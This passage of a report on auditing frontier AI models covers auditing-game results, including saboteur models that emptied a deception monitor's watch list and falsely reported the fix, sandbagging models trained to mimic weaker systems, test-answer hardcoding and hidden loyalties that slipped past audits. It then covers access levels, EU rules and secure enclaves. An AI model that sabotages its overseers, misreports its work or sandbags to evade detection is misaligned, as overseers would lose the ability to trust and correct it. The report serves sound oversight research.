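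AuditBench compares finished tools more than levels of access, so these results don't show that activations are useless to an auditor. Most of the advantage of the best black-box tools seems to come from the helper model, since the same methods without it were no better than chat. Most of the white-box tools, by contrast, read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts.

"Black-box" access in AuditBench includes prefilling and raw text completion, which most customers do not get. A developer can easily offer an API without these features, so an auditor who wants to use the most successful methods in AuditBench has to request them specifically.

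Text completion may also have succeeded largely because of how researchers planted the behaviours. When used with a helper model, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles the document training they had just had. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

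Internal tools helped the agent find one of the behaviours but not another. The first was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the model discussed specific legislation. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, whose features pointed to AI governance. With the best black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. The second behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No internal tool helped the agent find this, probably because generic prompts contained nothing to trigger it. With persona sampling and a helper, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

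Auditors can also fail to benefit from a useful tool. Agents given text completion never used it in two-thirds of runs. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and often pursued Petri's ideas instead of their own. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have. One model cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems in that model, but the agents still asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Auditors probably need time before the testing period to practise with the tools on models whose faults they know.

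### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

The auditing game closest to real pre-deployment testing tested only one level of access. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three saboteurs, which deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working for Anthropic, and compared them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios, as it would before a real release. A researcher who normally helps run these audits then had two hours to classify the models.

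The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI for deceptive behaviour, emptied the program's list of things to look for and reported that it had fixed the problem. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The evidence came from the models' actions, written reasoning and prefilled answers, and the published account does not mention any use of activations.

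The game compared a human working with the automated auditor against the automated auditor alone. Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its report and average scores. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour, hid this evidence. An outside auditor who received only average scores from a developer could easily miss the same two saboteurs. Developers can grant access to transcripts much more easily than access to weights, and in this game transcript access was what mattered for detecting the sabotage.

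Treutlein and colleagues stress that the saboteurs had no training in concealment. The sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find, and the researcher knew what kind of fault to look for.

Knowing what to look for can matter more than access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) planted loyalty to a particular party in several models. Five black-box techniques never detected it, even when the auditors knew the condition that triggered it. The behaviour appeared in the automated audits only when the auditors also knew which party the model was loyal to. Even then it was hard to identify, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations without loyalty training.

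### Models that underperformed on purpose

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, varied what the same auditors were allowed to do with the same models. The researchers, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into a red team that built five models and a blue team that had to identify which ones were sandbagging. The blue team had the models' weights throughout. The first phase lasted 160 person-hours, and the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and use linear probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. The second phase added 80 person-hours and allowed fine-tuning.

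The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to give each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90%.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
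| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It first described Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the output probabilities of a smaller Llama model, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest but weaker system. The blue team's probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks, but the team didn't rely on them, partly because double negatives also set them off, as the red team had intended.

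The team changed its verdict on Cedar after fine-tuning it on a single correct solution from each of several tests, which sharply raised its scores on those tests. The same method would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. Instead, it trained Oak on other kinds of task and saw no improvement on hacking. This wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak, so the extra access led the team to abandon a correct answer.

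Fine-tuning also caused false alarms. Baobab had not been hiding anything, but its score on a science test rose by 10 percentage points after training on one solution, and the team continued to suspect it. Such false alarms matter much less for a claim that a capability stays below a bound than for a claim that a model doesn't sandbag, because the auditor can support a bound without knowing why the model scored lower before training.

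Besides changing the team's access, the second phase gave the team more time, as well as correct solutions written by a stronger model. An auditor testing the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to use, so human experts would have to write the solutions. That may not be feasible for long research tasks.

The model Yew shows the value of ordinary documentation. The blue team found Yew suspicious largely because they expected a model of its apparent size to perform better. The game's rules didn't let them find out how the red team had made it, but in a real audit the developer could tell the auditors how a model was made.

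### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal and colleagues asked how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more data or compute. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could read, how many queries or transcripts it learned from, and how many parameters it had. They ran each combination 64 times and measured how well the probe performed.

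The first level of access covered only the model's output. The next added output probabilities or raw scores, and later levels added the activations (not the weights) of hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

| Task | What the probe had to do | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Data and compute |
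| Manipulation | Detect that a developer had returned the response to a different input | Access |
| Lie detection | Decide whether a language model's reply was a lie | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. The number of queries limits the accuracy of that estimate. For a simple average, using 100 queries instead of 4 cuts the typical random error to a fifth. In the experiment, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01–0.03, while larger probes reduced it by 0.02–0.10.

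Auditors may still need internal access to measure how strongly a model's prediction depends on a particular concept, which is different from the gap between two groups' averages. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used steering to measure this dependence and often found substantial bias in language models where a black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed some of the bias, so better prompts might have found it too.

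Detecting manipulation depends much more on access. Suppose an auditor asks how a classifier treats one applicant, and the developer sends back the response to another applicant who got a more convenient result. The prediction alone doesn't reveal the switch, and the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data and compute it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains information about the input that later layers discard. The audited models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers won't carry over to a language model. More access might still help there, because an auditor who suspects a developer of substituting responses needs evidence that is harder to fake than an answer.

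### Detecting lies, including new kinds

The lie detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model to deceive, and a reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by about 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

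| AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for lacking access to one layer's activations. The activations may also be easier to obtain than the extra transcripts, since examples of certain lies are hard to collect. The developer would not have to reveal much, because the probe used only the layer's average activations over the reply, compressed to 256 numbers.

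The value of access varied a lot between models. The AUROC from text alone was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Mistral's model was also an exception in that deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for having no access to layers. An access requirement based on one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

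The results were much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in the training examples. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Goyal and colleagues tested three new kinds:

- The model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful intention.
- It chooses a different answer under such pressure from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
- It claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

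With 3,000 training transcripts, scores on the second kind of transcript were close to chance (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). Scores were best when the probe was given output probabilities but no hidden layers, and fell modestly as layers were added. When probes were given hidden layers, training them on more transcripts of the original kind tended to make them slightly worse on new kinds. A probe 25 times larger improved the average score by only 0.03.

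A likely reason is that the probes partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. They never received the system prompt, but it affects the activations of the reply. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same problem in other probes. If these probes did learn to recognise the instruction, the 0.13 gain overstates how much one layer reveals about lying in general. An auditor who can obtain 3,000 labelled transcripts would probably do better to cover several kinds of lie than just one.

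### How well these models stand in for a new one

Several of these studies used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, so their results are only partly independent. It was the basis for AuditBench's main results, both sandbaggers and the rebuilt game model, and it was one of the four models in the lie detection task. Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024 and answers without a long chain of thought, whereas current frontier models reason at length and often recognise tests. The saboteurs were built from Sonnet 4.5 and were much closer to a product that a developer would release.

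How researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. Across AuditBench's tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. This difference came entirely from training methods and was more than four times the largest average gain from white-box tools. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for race, gender or age biases planted in models for clinical use. The agent's success with black-box methods had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned its own bias. A high success rate in such tests may mainly reflect how often models mention their planted faults.

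Planted faults may not always be easier to find than natural ones, so auditors can't treat their success rates on planted faults as upper limits. Some planted faults probably are easier to find, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag without reasoning first, which left no written reasoning for auditors to check. A model that has to work out when to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, but it might also resist fine-tuning better than their models did.

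In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that arose naturally in two models, instead of planting faults. One example was a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. They then edited the prompts, measured whether the behaviour changed, and asked AI agents to predict the result of each edit. Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also read the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in words.

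None of the three tools improved the predictions, although the researchers had chosen them because they had helped in earlier games with planted faults. The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The researchers also tried different settings and different predicting models, but the result didn't change.

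This is the best evidence here that success on planted faults may not carry over, but most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone who can query the model can test a prompt edit directly. Auditors want internal evidence mainly for questions that such tests can't settle, such as whether a model internally represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable for such questions, but would treat any causal claim based on them as only suggestive.

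They also point out that most of the case studies in developers' system cards don't compare their findings with those of someone who read only the transcript. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the internal evidence added. An audit could include it with little extra work by having one reviewer record conclusions from the transcripts before another sees the tool's output.

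## Choosing an access class for a claim

A developer and an auditor have to agree on access before either knows what the tests will find. Several groups have published access levels that an agreement could adopt, but the groups grade different things and put the same tools at different levels. A drafter who copies a level by name may therefore not get the tools the claim requires.

### The schemes on offer

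Charnock and colleagues grade access to the model, information about it, and time for testing, then combine these grades into three levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of dangerous capabilities. At AL1, auditors can query the model before release, as well as earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version. They can also read the chain of thought and turn the safety filters on and off. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples, output probabilities and the filters' responses. AL3 adds gradients, the ability to view and change activations, the developer's full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the tests.

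The levels differ more in model access than in information or time. AL1 and AL2 both give auditors at least 20 business days, which is more than they have sometimes had. Apollo and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The information in AL1 is labelled "minimal", but it includes the architecture and performance of the safety filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as "substantial" information.

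Auditors usually need more time to use deeper access, but output probabilities can save time. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing "Yes" as its next word. Estimating that chance from samples, with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, takes about 10,000 runs, while the output probabilities give the exact figure in one run. This works only when the preceding text is fixed, so it doesn't work for an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning, because the reasoning may differ on every run.

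*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a whole company, including its security and internal decisions.

- **AAL-1:** The audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and uses an API. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.
- **AAL-2:** The auditor spends months at the company, gets grey-box access, repeats some of the developer's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one in use.
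- **AAL-3:** The auditor works with the company for years, with white-box access and the authority to examine any system or decision.
- **AAL-4:** Several audit teams add hardware checks and surprise inspections to catch a company that is actively cheating. One possible use is verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet achievable.

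The top assurance levels guard mainly against deception by the company, not by the model. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. A higher assurance level therefore can't by itself establish that a model has no hidden objective.

Two other documents each set a single standard instead of levels. In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, where Brundage works, proposed minimum access for outside evaluators. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires "adequate" access to the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

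| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | Where reading activations comes in | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | How far an auditor can see into and change the model | Black-, grey- and white-box, with documents separate | Grey-box | Not graded |
| Seth and Sankarapu | All access, on one scale | Five, from behavioural to state-embedded | Grey-box | Not graded |
| Charnock and colleagues | Model access, information and time | AL1 to AL3 | AL3, though they call it grey-box | At least 20 business days, more at AL3 |
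| Brundage and colleagues | Confidence in a conclusion about a company | AAL-1 to AAL-4 | AAL-2 | From a few weeks to continuous |
| Apollo Research and AVERI | Access for tests of loss of control | One minimum | In the minimum | Not specified |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Whether access is adequate for the test | None | "As appropriate" | At least 20 business days for most tests |

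### Where the schemes disagree

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt one shared set of black-box, grey-box and white-box access levels. The existing schemes show why a shared set would help, but also why three labels won't be enough.

For example, Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, repeat that definition but then list fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. They reserve white-box for fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), which would let the auditor penalise refusals directly without writing harmful answers for the model to imitate. The distinction is reasonable, but it means "white-box" covers different permissions in each paper.

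Charnock and colleagues list reading activations as a grey-box method but leave it out of AL2, their grey-box level. It appears only at AL3, together with the ability to change activations. An auditor who wants to run a linear probe only needs to read activations, so a developer that followed the levels literally would have to either refuse the request or give the auditor much more access than the probe requires.

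The schemes also disagree about raw token scores, which Brundage and colleagues include in black-box access and Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box.

Papers differ on whether access to documents belongs on the same scale as access to the model. Casper and colleagues keep the two separate, as do Charnock and colleagues, who add that a developer can choose a different level for each. Brundage and colleagues combine them, which makes sense because they aim to assess whole companies, and that can't be done from the model alone.

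Seth and Sankarapu credit their single scale to Casper and colleagues, but describe the borrowed scheme as having four levels in one place and five in another. Casper and colleagues do have five terms, but Seth and Sankarapu's five add state-embedded verification and leave out de facto white-box access. The omission is odd because their proposed pilot, in which auditors run tests on sealed weights, comes close to de facto white-box access.

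To avoid these disputes, an agreement could state, for example, that the auditor may record activations at any layer for up to 50,000 prompts of its choosing, but may not change the activations.

### A minimum for outside evaluators

Apollo Research and AVERI recommend that evaluators always get access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, activations and all relevant tools. They also recommend that if a developer steers its model to reduce its awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the equivalent. More generally, they recommend giving outside evaluators whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

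An auditor with only outputs can't tell how much test awareness affected a particular result, and that is enough to support the recommendation. Apollo and AVERI argue for a stronger assumption, that a model is always aware of being tested and that this materially affects the results. That goes further than the evidence, since Anthropic's steering experiments mostly produced modest changes in behaviour.

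Charnock and colleagues seem to disagree, because they place white-box access beyond the current state of the art. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models. Much of this disagreement is about labels. Apollo and AVERI call their proposal "white-box", but every specific item in the minimum access they propose is black-box or grey-box on Charnock and colleagues' list of methods. Steering, which changes activations, is the only access they request that is white-box on that list.

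The remaining disagreement is about what "state of the art" means. Charnock and colleagues judge it mainly by the access developers have already given outsiders. The EU Code defines it as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Apollo and AVERI's position fits this definition better, because Anthropic has already steered several of its own models and published the results. But Charnock and colleagues are right that such access is experimental for outside evaluators, who would have to learn a developer's tools within a short testing period.

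Parity with internal evaluators is probably the easiest recommendation to put into practice. The tools already exist, and a developer that has relied on them can't easily argue that they are useless. But parity gives auditors nothing if the developer never examines its model's activations. It could also discourage a developer from examining them, since any tool its own evaluators relied on would become available to auditors. A fixed minimum level of access would remove much of that disincentive.

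### What the EU Code requires, and of whom

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a developer to give the team evaluating a model adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must also provide relevant training data, past test results, computing power, engineering support and enough time.

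The Code's standard for this access is no lower for external evaluators, although Apollo Research describes it as the access for in-house evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5, developers must give independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also applies the list to external evaluators in *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The Code does allow background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights.

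The words "as appropriate" are more open to dispute, because a developer could argue that a particular test doesn't need activations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code recognises three standards of appropriateness: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They think the minimum is AL1, which includes no activations. On that reading, a developer could give an auditor only black-box access and still claim to follow the Code, although they warn that meeting one of the standards doesn't guarantee compliance.

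Appendix 3.4 does not mention fine-tuning or steering, but Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations that minimise the risk of sandbagging and gives fine-tuning as one way to do this. It also requires evaluators to be at least as good at eliciting capabilities as the relevant attackers. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, its auditors therefore have a strong case for fine-tuning access before release.

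These provisions apply to few companies. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers covered by Article 55 of the AI Act, and only those that sign the Code commit to following it. Signatories can also do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- The model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment.
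- The developer made an early search for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of which covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

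The European Commission is still working out the details. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An auditor negotiating with a signatory can already cite Appendix 3.5, which is a firmer basis for a request than the developer's goodwill.

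### From a claim to the access it needs

Drafters can start from what the auditor has to do to test the claim. Four classes cover most cases:

- **Seeing outputs and reasoning:** The auditor chooses the inputs and reads the answers, actions and raw chain of thought, including those of versions with reduced safeguards.
- **Reading activations:** The auditor also records activations, but can't change them.
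- **Intervening:** The auditor changes the activations, the written reasoning or the weights through an interface that the developer runs.
- **Full access:** The auditor gets the weights, checkpoints and training data.

An agreement doesn't have to grant the access classes in order. A developer can let an auditor fine-tune a model without showing them any activations, or search the training data without giving them access to the weights.

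Seth and Sankarapu match four types of claim to evidence, and consider mechanistic evidence necessary only for claims that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They don't specify how much access each claim requires, and mechanistic evidence may not be enough even where it is necessary. The table below is this report's own synthesis of the experiments on each method, not a published standard.

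| Claim | Least access that could support it | Evidence to require | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | Outputs | Successes on fresh tasks, with full transcripts | The model may have found or copied the solutions |
| A capability stays below a bound | Outputs and reasoning from a helpful-only version, plus fine-tuning | The best score from many attempts to raise it, with the whole confidence interval below the bound | A better method or dataset might raise the score further |
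| A safeguard holds | Outputs, with filters the auditor can switch off, and documents on how they work | No success by skilled attackers in a stated number of hours | Other attackers may have more time or better ideas |
| A bad tendency is rare in real use | Transcripts of real use | A rate from a fair sample, corrected for cases the monitor misses | Use may change, and some bad behaviour may look innocent in the text |
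| The model rarely recognises a particular test | Activations | Results from a detector with known miss and false alarm rates, on the version for release | The detector may miss some kinds of awareness |
| Recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour | Activations and steering | Results for each scenario, with control vectors and a measure of the awareness that remains | Steering may change other ideas or leave awareness in place |
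| A safeguard came from a particular stage of training | Interventions on checkpoints from before and after that stage | A representation that affects refusals much more after the stage than before | Something else may have changed during the same stage |
| Detectors that find a stated share of planted objectives find none | Activations, fine-tuning and a search of the training data | Miss rates on practice models that already pass behavioural tests | A real objective may not resemble the planted ones |
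| The model has no hidden objective | None of the four classes is enough | No current method can establish this | The parties should use a narrower claim |

An auditor can test the first four claims without activations, and should start with less demanding requests, such as full transcripts instead of average scores, or a fine-tuning interface. Activations could still help explain a suspiciously low score, but a developer's refusal to share them doesn't make these claims untestable.

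None of the claims requires the auditor to hold a copy of the weights. A copy is most useful when the auditor doubts the developer's honesty, for example if the results might come from a different model. It also helps when the auditor wants to try a method the developer hasn't built an interface for.

A developer providing access to activations could limit the number of layers and let the auditor choose which ones. One layer provided most of the benefit in Goyal and colleagues' lie detection experiment, but the best layer may depend on the tool.

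Many safety claims combine several of the claims in the table. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't disable monitoring software when it works inside a company. Outputs can show that it didn't do so in 500 simulated sessions. To extend the claim to real work, the auditor also needs evidence that the model would behave the same way if it thought the situation was real, which requires steering or transcripts of real sessions. If the developer grants neither, the parties should limit the claim to the simulated sessions. Seth and Sankarapu similarly think governments should ask for narrower claims if their pilot can't make mechanistic evidence reproducible.

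### Least access and unexpected leads

Each permission beyond what a claim requires gives someone another way to leak or misuse the model and takes up the developer's staff time. RUSI recommends giving people only the access their task requires (least privilege), sharing as little data as possible, and setting time limits.

Limits also reduce the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tries 20 probes on a clean model, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Seth and Sankarapu would fix a computing budget in advance, such as one day on a single high-end AI chip, partly to stop auditors from running probes until one reports a failure.

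However, auditors often can't predict which tool they will need. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game changed its mind about Cedar only after fine-tuning it, and Anthropic sometimes learned more about Mythos Preview's misbehaviour from the training data than from the model's representations. An agreement that covers only the tools that seem necessary at the start might prevent discoveries like these.

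A strict rule of least access would also give the developer a lot of control over the investigation, because the developer usually chooses the claim and the claim determines the access. A company worried about its model's internals could make only claims that don't require anyone to look at them.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to choose their methods and adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge. RUSI emphasizes security but also recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-like access. One of its questions is how the parties could expand the scope during an evaluation and resolve disputes about scope.

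Despite the risk of fishing, an auditor can look for leads anywhere, provided that no lead counts as a finding until it passes a second test on fresh examples. In the example with 20 probes, the search would produce one false lead on average. A second test with a 5% false alarm rate and independent errors would reduce the expected number to 0.05. The second test should preferably use a different method, because a probe that reacts to double negatives will make the same mistake on fresh examples.

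The best arrangement is probably a basic package of access for the stated claim, with further access held in reserve. Some of the reserve could open automatically. For instance, if a detector found unspoken test awareness in more than 2% of transcripts, the auditor would get steering for those scenarios within two business days, and five extra days to use it. The developer would have to build and test the steering interface before the audit began, because it probably couldn't set one up in two days. Fixed triggers can't cover a lead nobody expected, so the agreement could also set aside a fifth of the testing time and computing budget for experiments the auditor doesn't have to justify beforehand.

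## Running the tests securely with pass marks fixed in advance

An agreement that grants access to activations must also specify whose computer runs the tests, what leaves that computer, and which results count as a pass. Developers worry about theft and leaks. Auditors need to keep their test prompts secret, because a developer that sees them may train its next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

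### What deeper access could leak

Even raw token scores reveal something about a model's architecture. The model computes them by multiplying its last list of activations, *h*, by a fixed table of weights, *W*:

scores = W h

If *h* has 8,192 numbers, at most 8,192 lists of scores can be independent, and every further list is a weighted sum of those. Someone who collects 10,000 full lists can therefore work out the length of *h*, which developers may want to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could also help someone recover some of the weights.

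The risk depends on how much data the auditor takes away. Suppose an auditor records one layer's activations, at two bytes each, while a model writes 50,000 replies of 500 tokens each.

| What leaves the developer's computers | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations for every token | 410 GB |
| Average activations for each reply | 0.8 GB |
| One probe score for each reply | 0.1 MB |

The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at the same precision, so copying them at 1 GB a day would take more than two years. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) recommends limiting bandwidth for this reason. An auditor who receives only probe scores can't extract much of the model by any method.

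In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and someone posted the weights on BitTorrent. RUSI, whose report Google supported, classes this leak as accidental exposure. It distinguishes the risks of reading a model's internals, mainly theft and imitation, from the risks of writing to them. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the session, a change to the weights affects everyone who later uses that copy. An auditor should therefore alter only a separate copy that the developer never deploys.

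Training methods can leak through documents and conversation. Charnock and colleagues note that a detailed account of the training data may show competitors how a developer selects it, and that auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as transcripts with details about pathogens, or prompts that defeat a safeguard. Seth and Sankarapu add that if a test locates the components behind a model's refusals, an attacker can learn from it what to disable. The danger is greater for models with public weights, since attackers can't reach a closed model's components without first breaking in.

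### Interfaces, rooms and tests run by the developer

A restricted interface lets an auditor request specific operations, such as "return the activations at layer 40", while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* describes the aim as giving researchers the minimum access they need for their work. The developer can log each request, cap the number of requests, and issue accounts that expire automatically. Expiry helps limit stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than needed, which RUSI lists as risks that make all the others worse. The main drawback is the engineering time needed to build and test each operation.

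On-site rooms allow more improvisation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) suggests secure rooms on a developer's campus where auditors would have unrestricted white-box access. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections for devices the company doesn't own. An auditor would typically work on the developer's computers and leave with notes that the developer has checked.

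*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* preferred on-site testing but called it unfeasible in 2025, mainly because governments may see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty. Anthropic and OpenAI have since embedded private auditors, so this objection now applies mostly to inspections by foreign governments.

The easiest arrangement for a developer is to run the tests itself on inputs the auditor chooses. The auditor can withhold the labels and send the inputs at the last moment, but has to trust that the results came from the right model.

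*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy. It is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune or run a model, but it would also suit an audit. The provider divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers and, in training, a few steps. It saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if the numbers do. The customer later picks some blocks, and protected hardware recomputes them and compares the results.

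Because the provider commits to its records before it knows which blocks the customer will check, cheating is risky. Suppose it falsifies 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random. The chance of catching it is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

An auditor could use this when ordering fine-tuning to bring out a hidden capability. A developer that wanted a low score could quietly do only half the training. According to Jin and colleagues, checking 5% of the blocks would detect that 99.3% of the time. Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the developer altered 10% of the parameters at a single step, checking half of the blocks would detect it only 50–75% of the time, depending on block size.

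In the main tests on language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, record-keeping lengthened training by 11–36% and produced roughly 130 to 300 GB of data for every 2,048 training examples. The hardware needs to hold only one block at a time, which makes the method promising for larger models. But checks on a model's answers need more precise arithmetic than the 16-bit format used in the tests, because rounding errors in that format are large enough to hide tampering. The method also leaves the auditor's inputs visible to the developer.

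### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip, which uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The owner of the computer can't read it.
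3. The enclave computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report of the hashes.
4. The developer and the auditor each compare the report with the software they agreed to. They include a fresh random number in the request so that nobody can send them an old report.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

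Both sides need to inspect the code that runs in the enclave, because even a genuine enclave could send the weights to anyone if its program is carelessly written. If either side wants to hide some of its code, the enclave can restrict the hidden parts to a list of operations, such as adding numbers, that can't send data out.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log, where the enclave publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that it is the one the auditor tested. Parties to an agreement could use the same record to show that the developer didn't change the model between the audit and the release.

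Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced only 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but its own prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the comparison between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the GPU. Compression also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test to 51.4%, from 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

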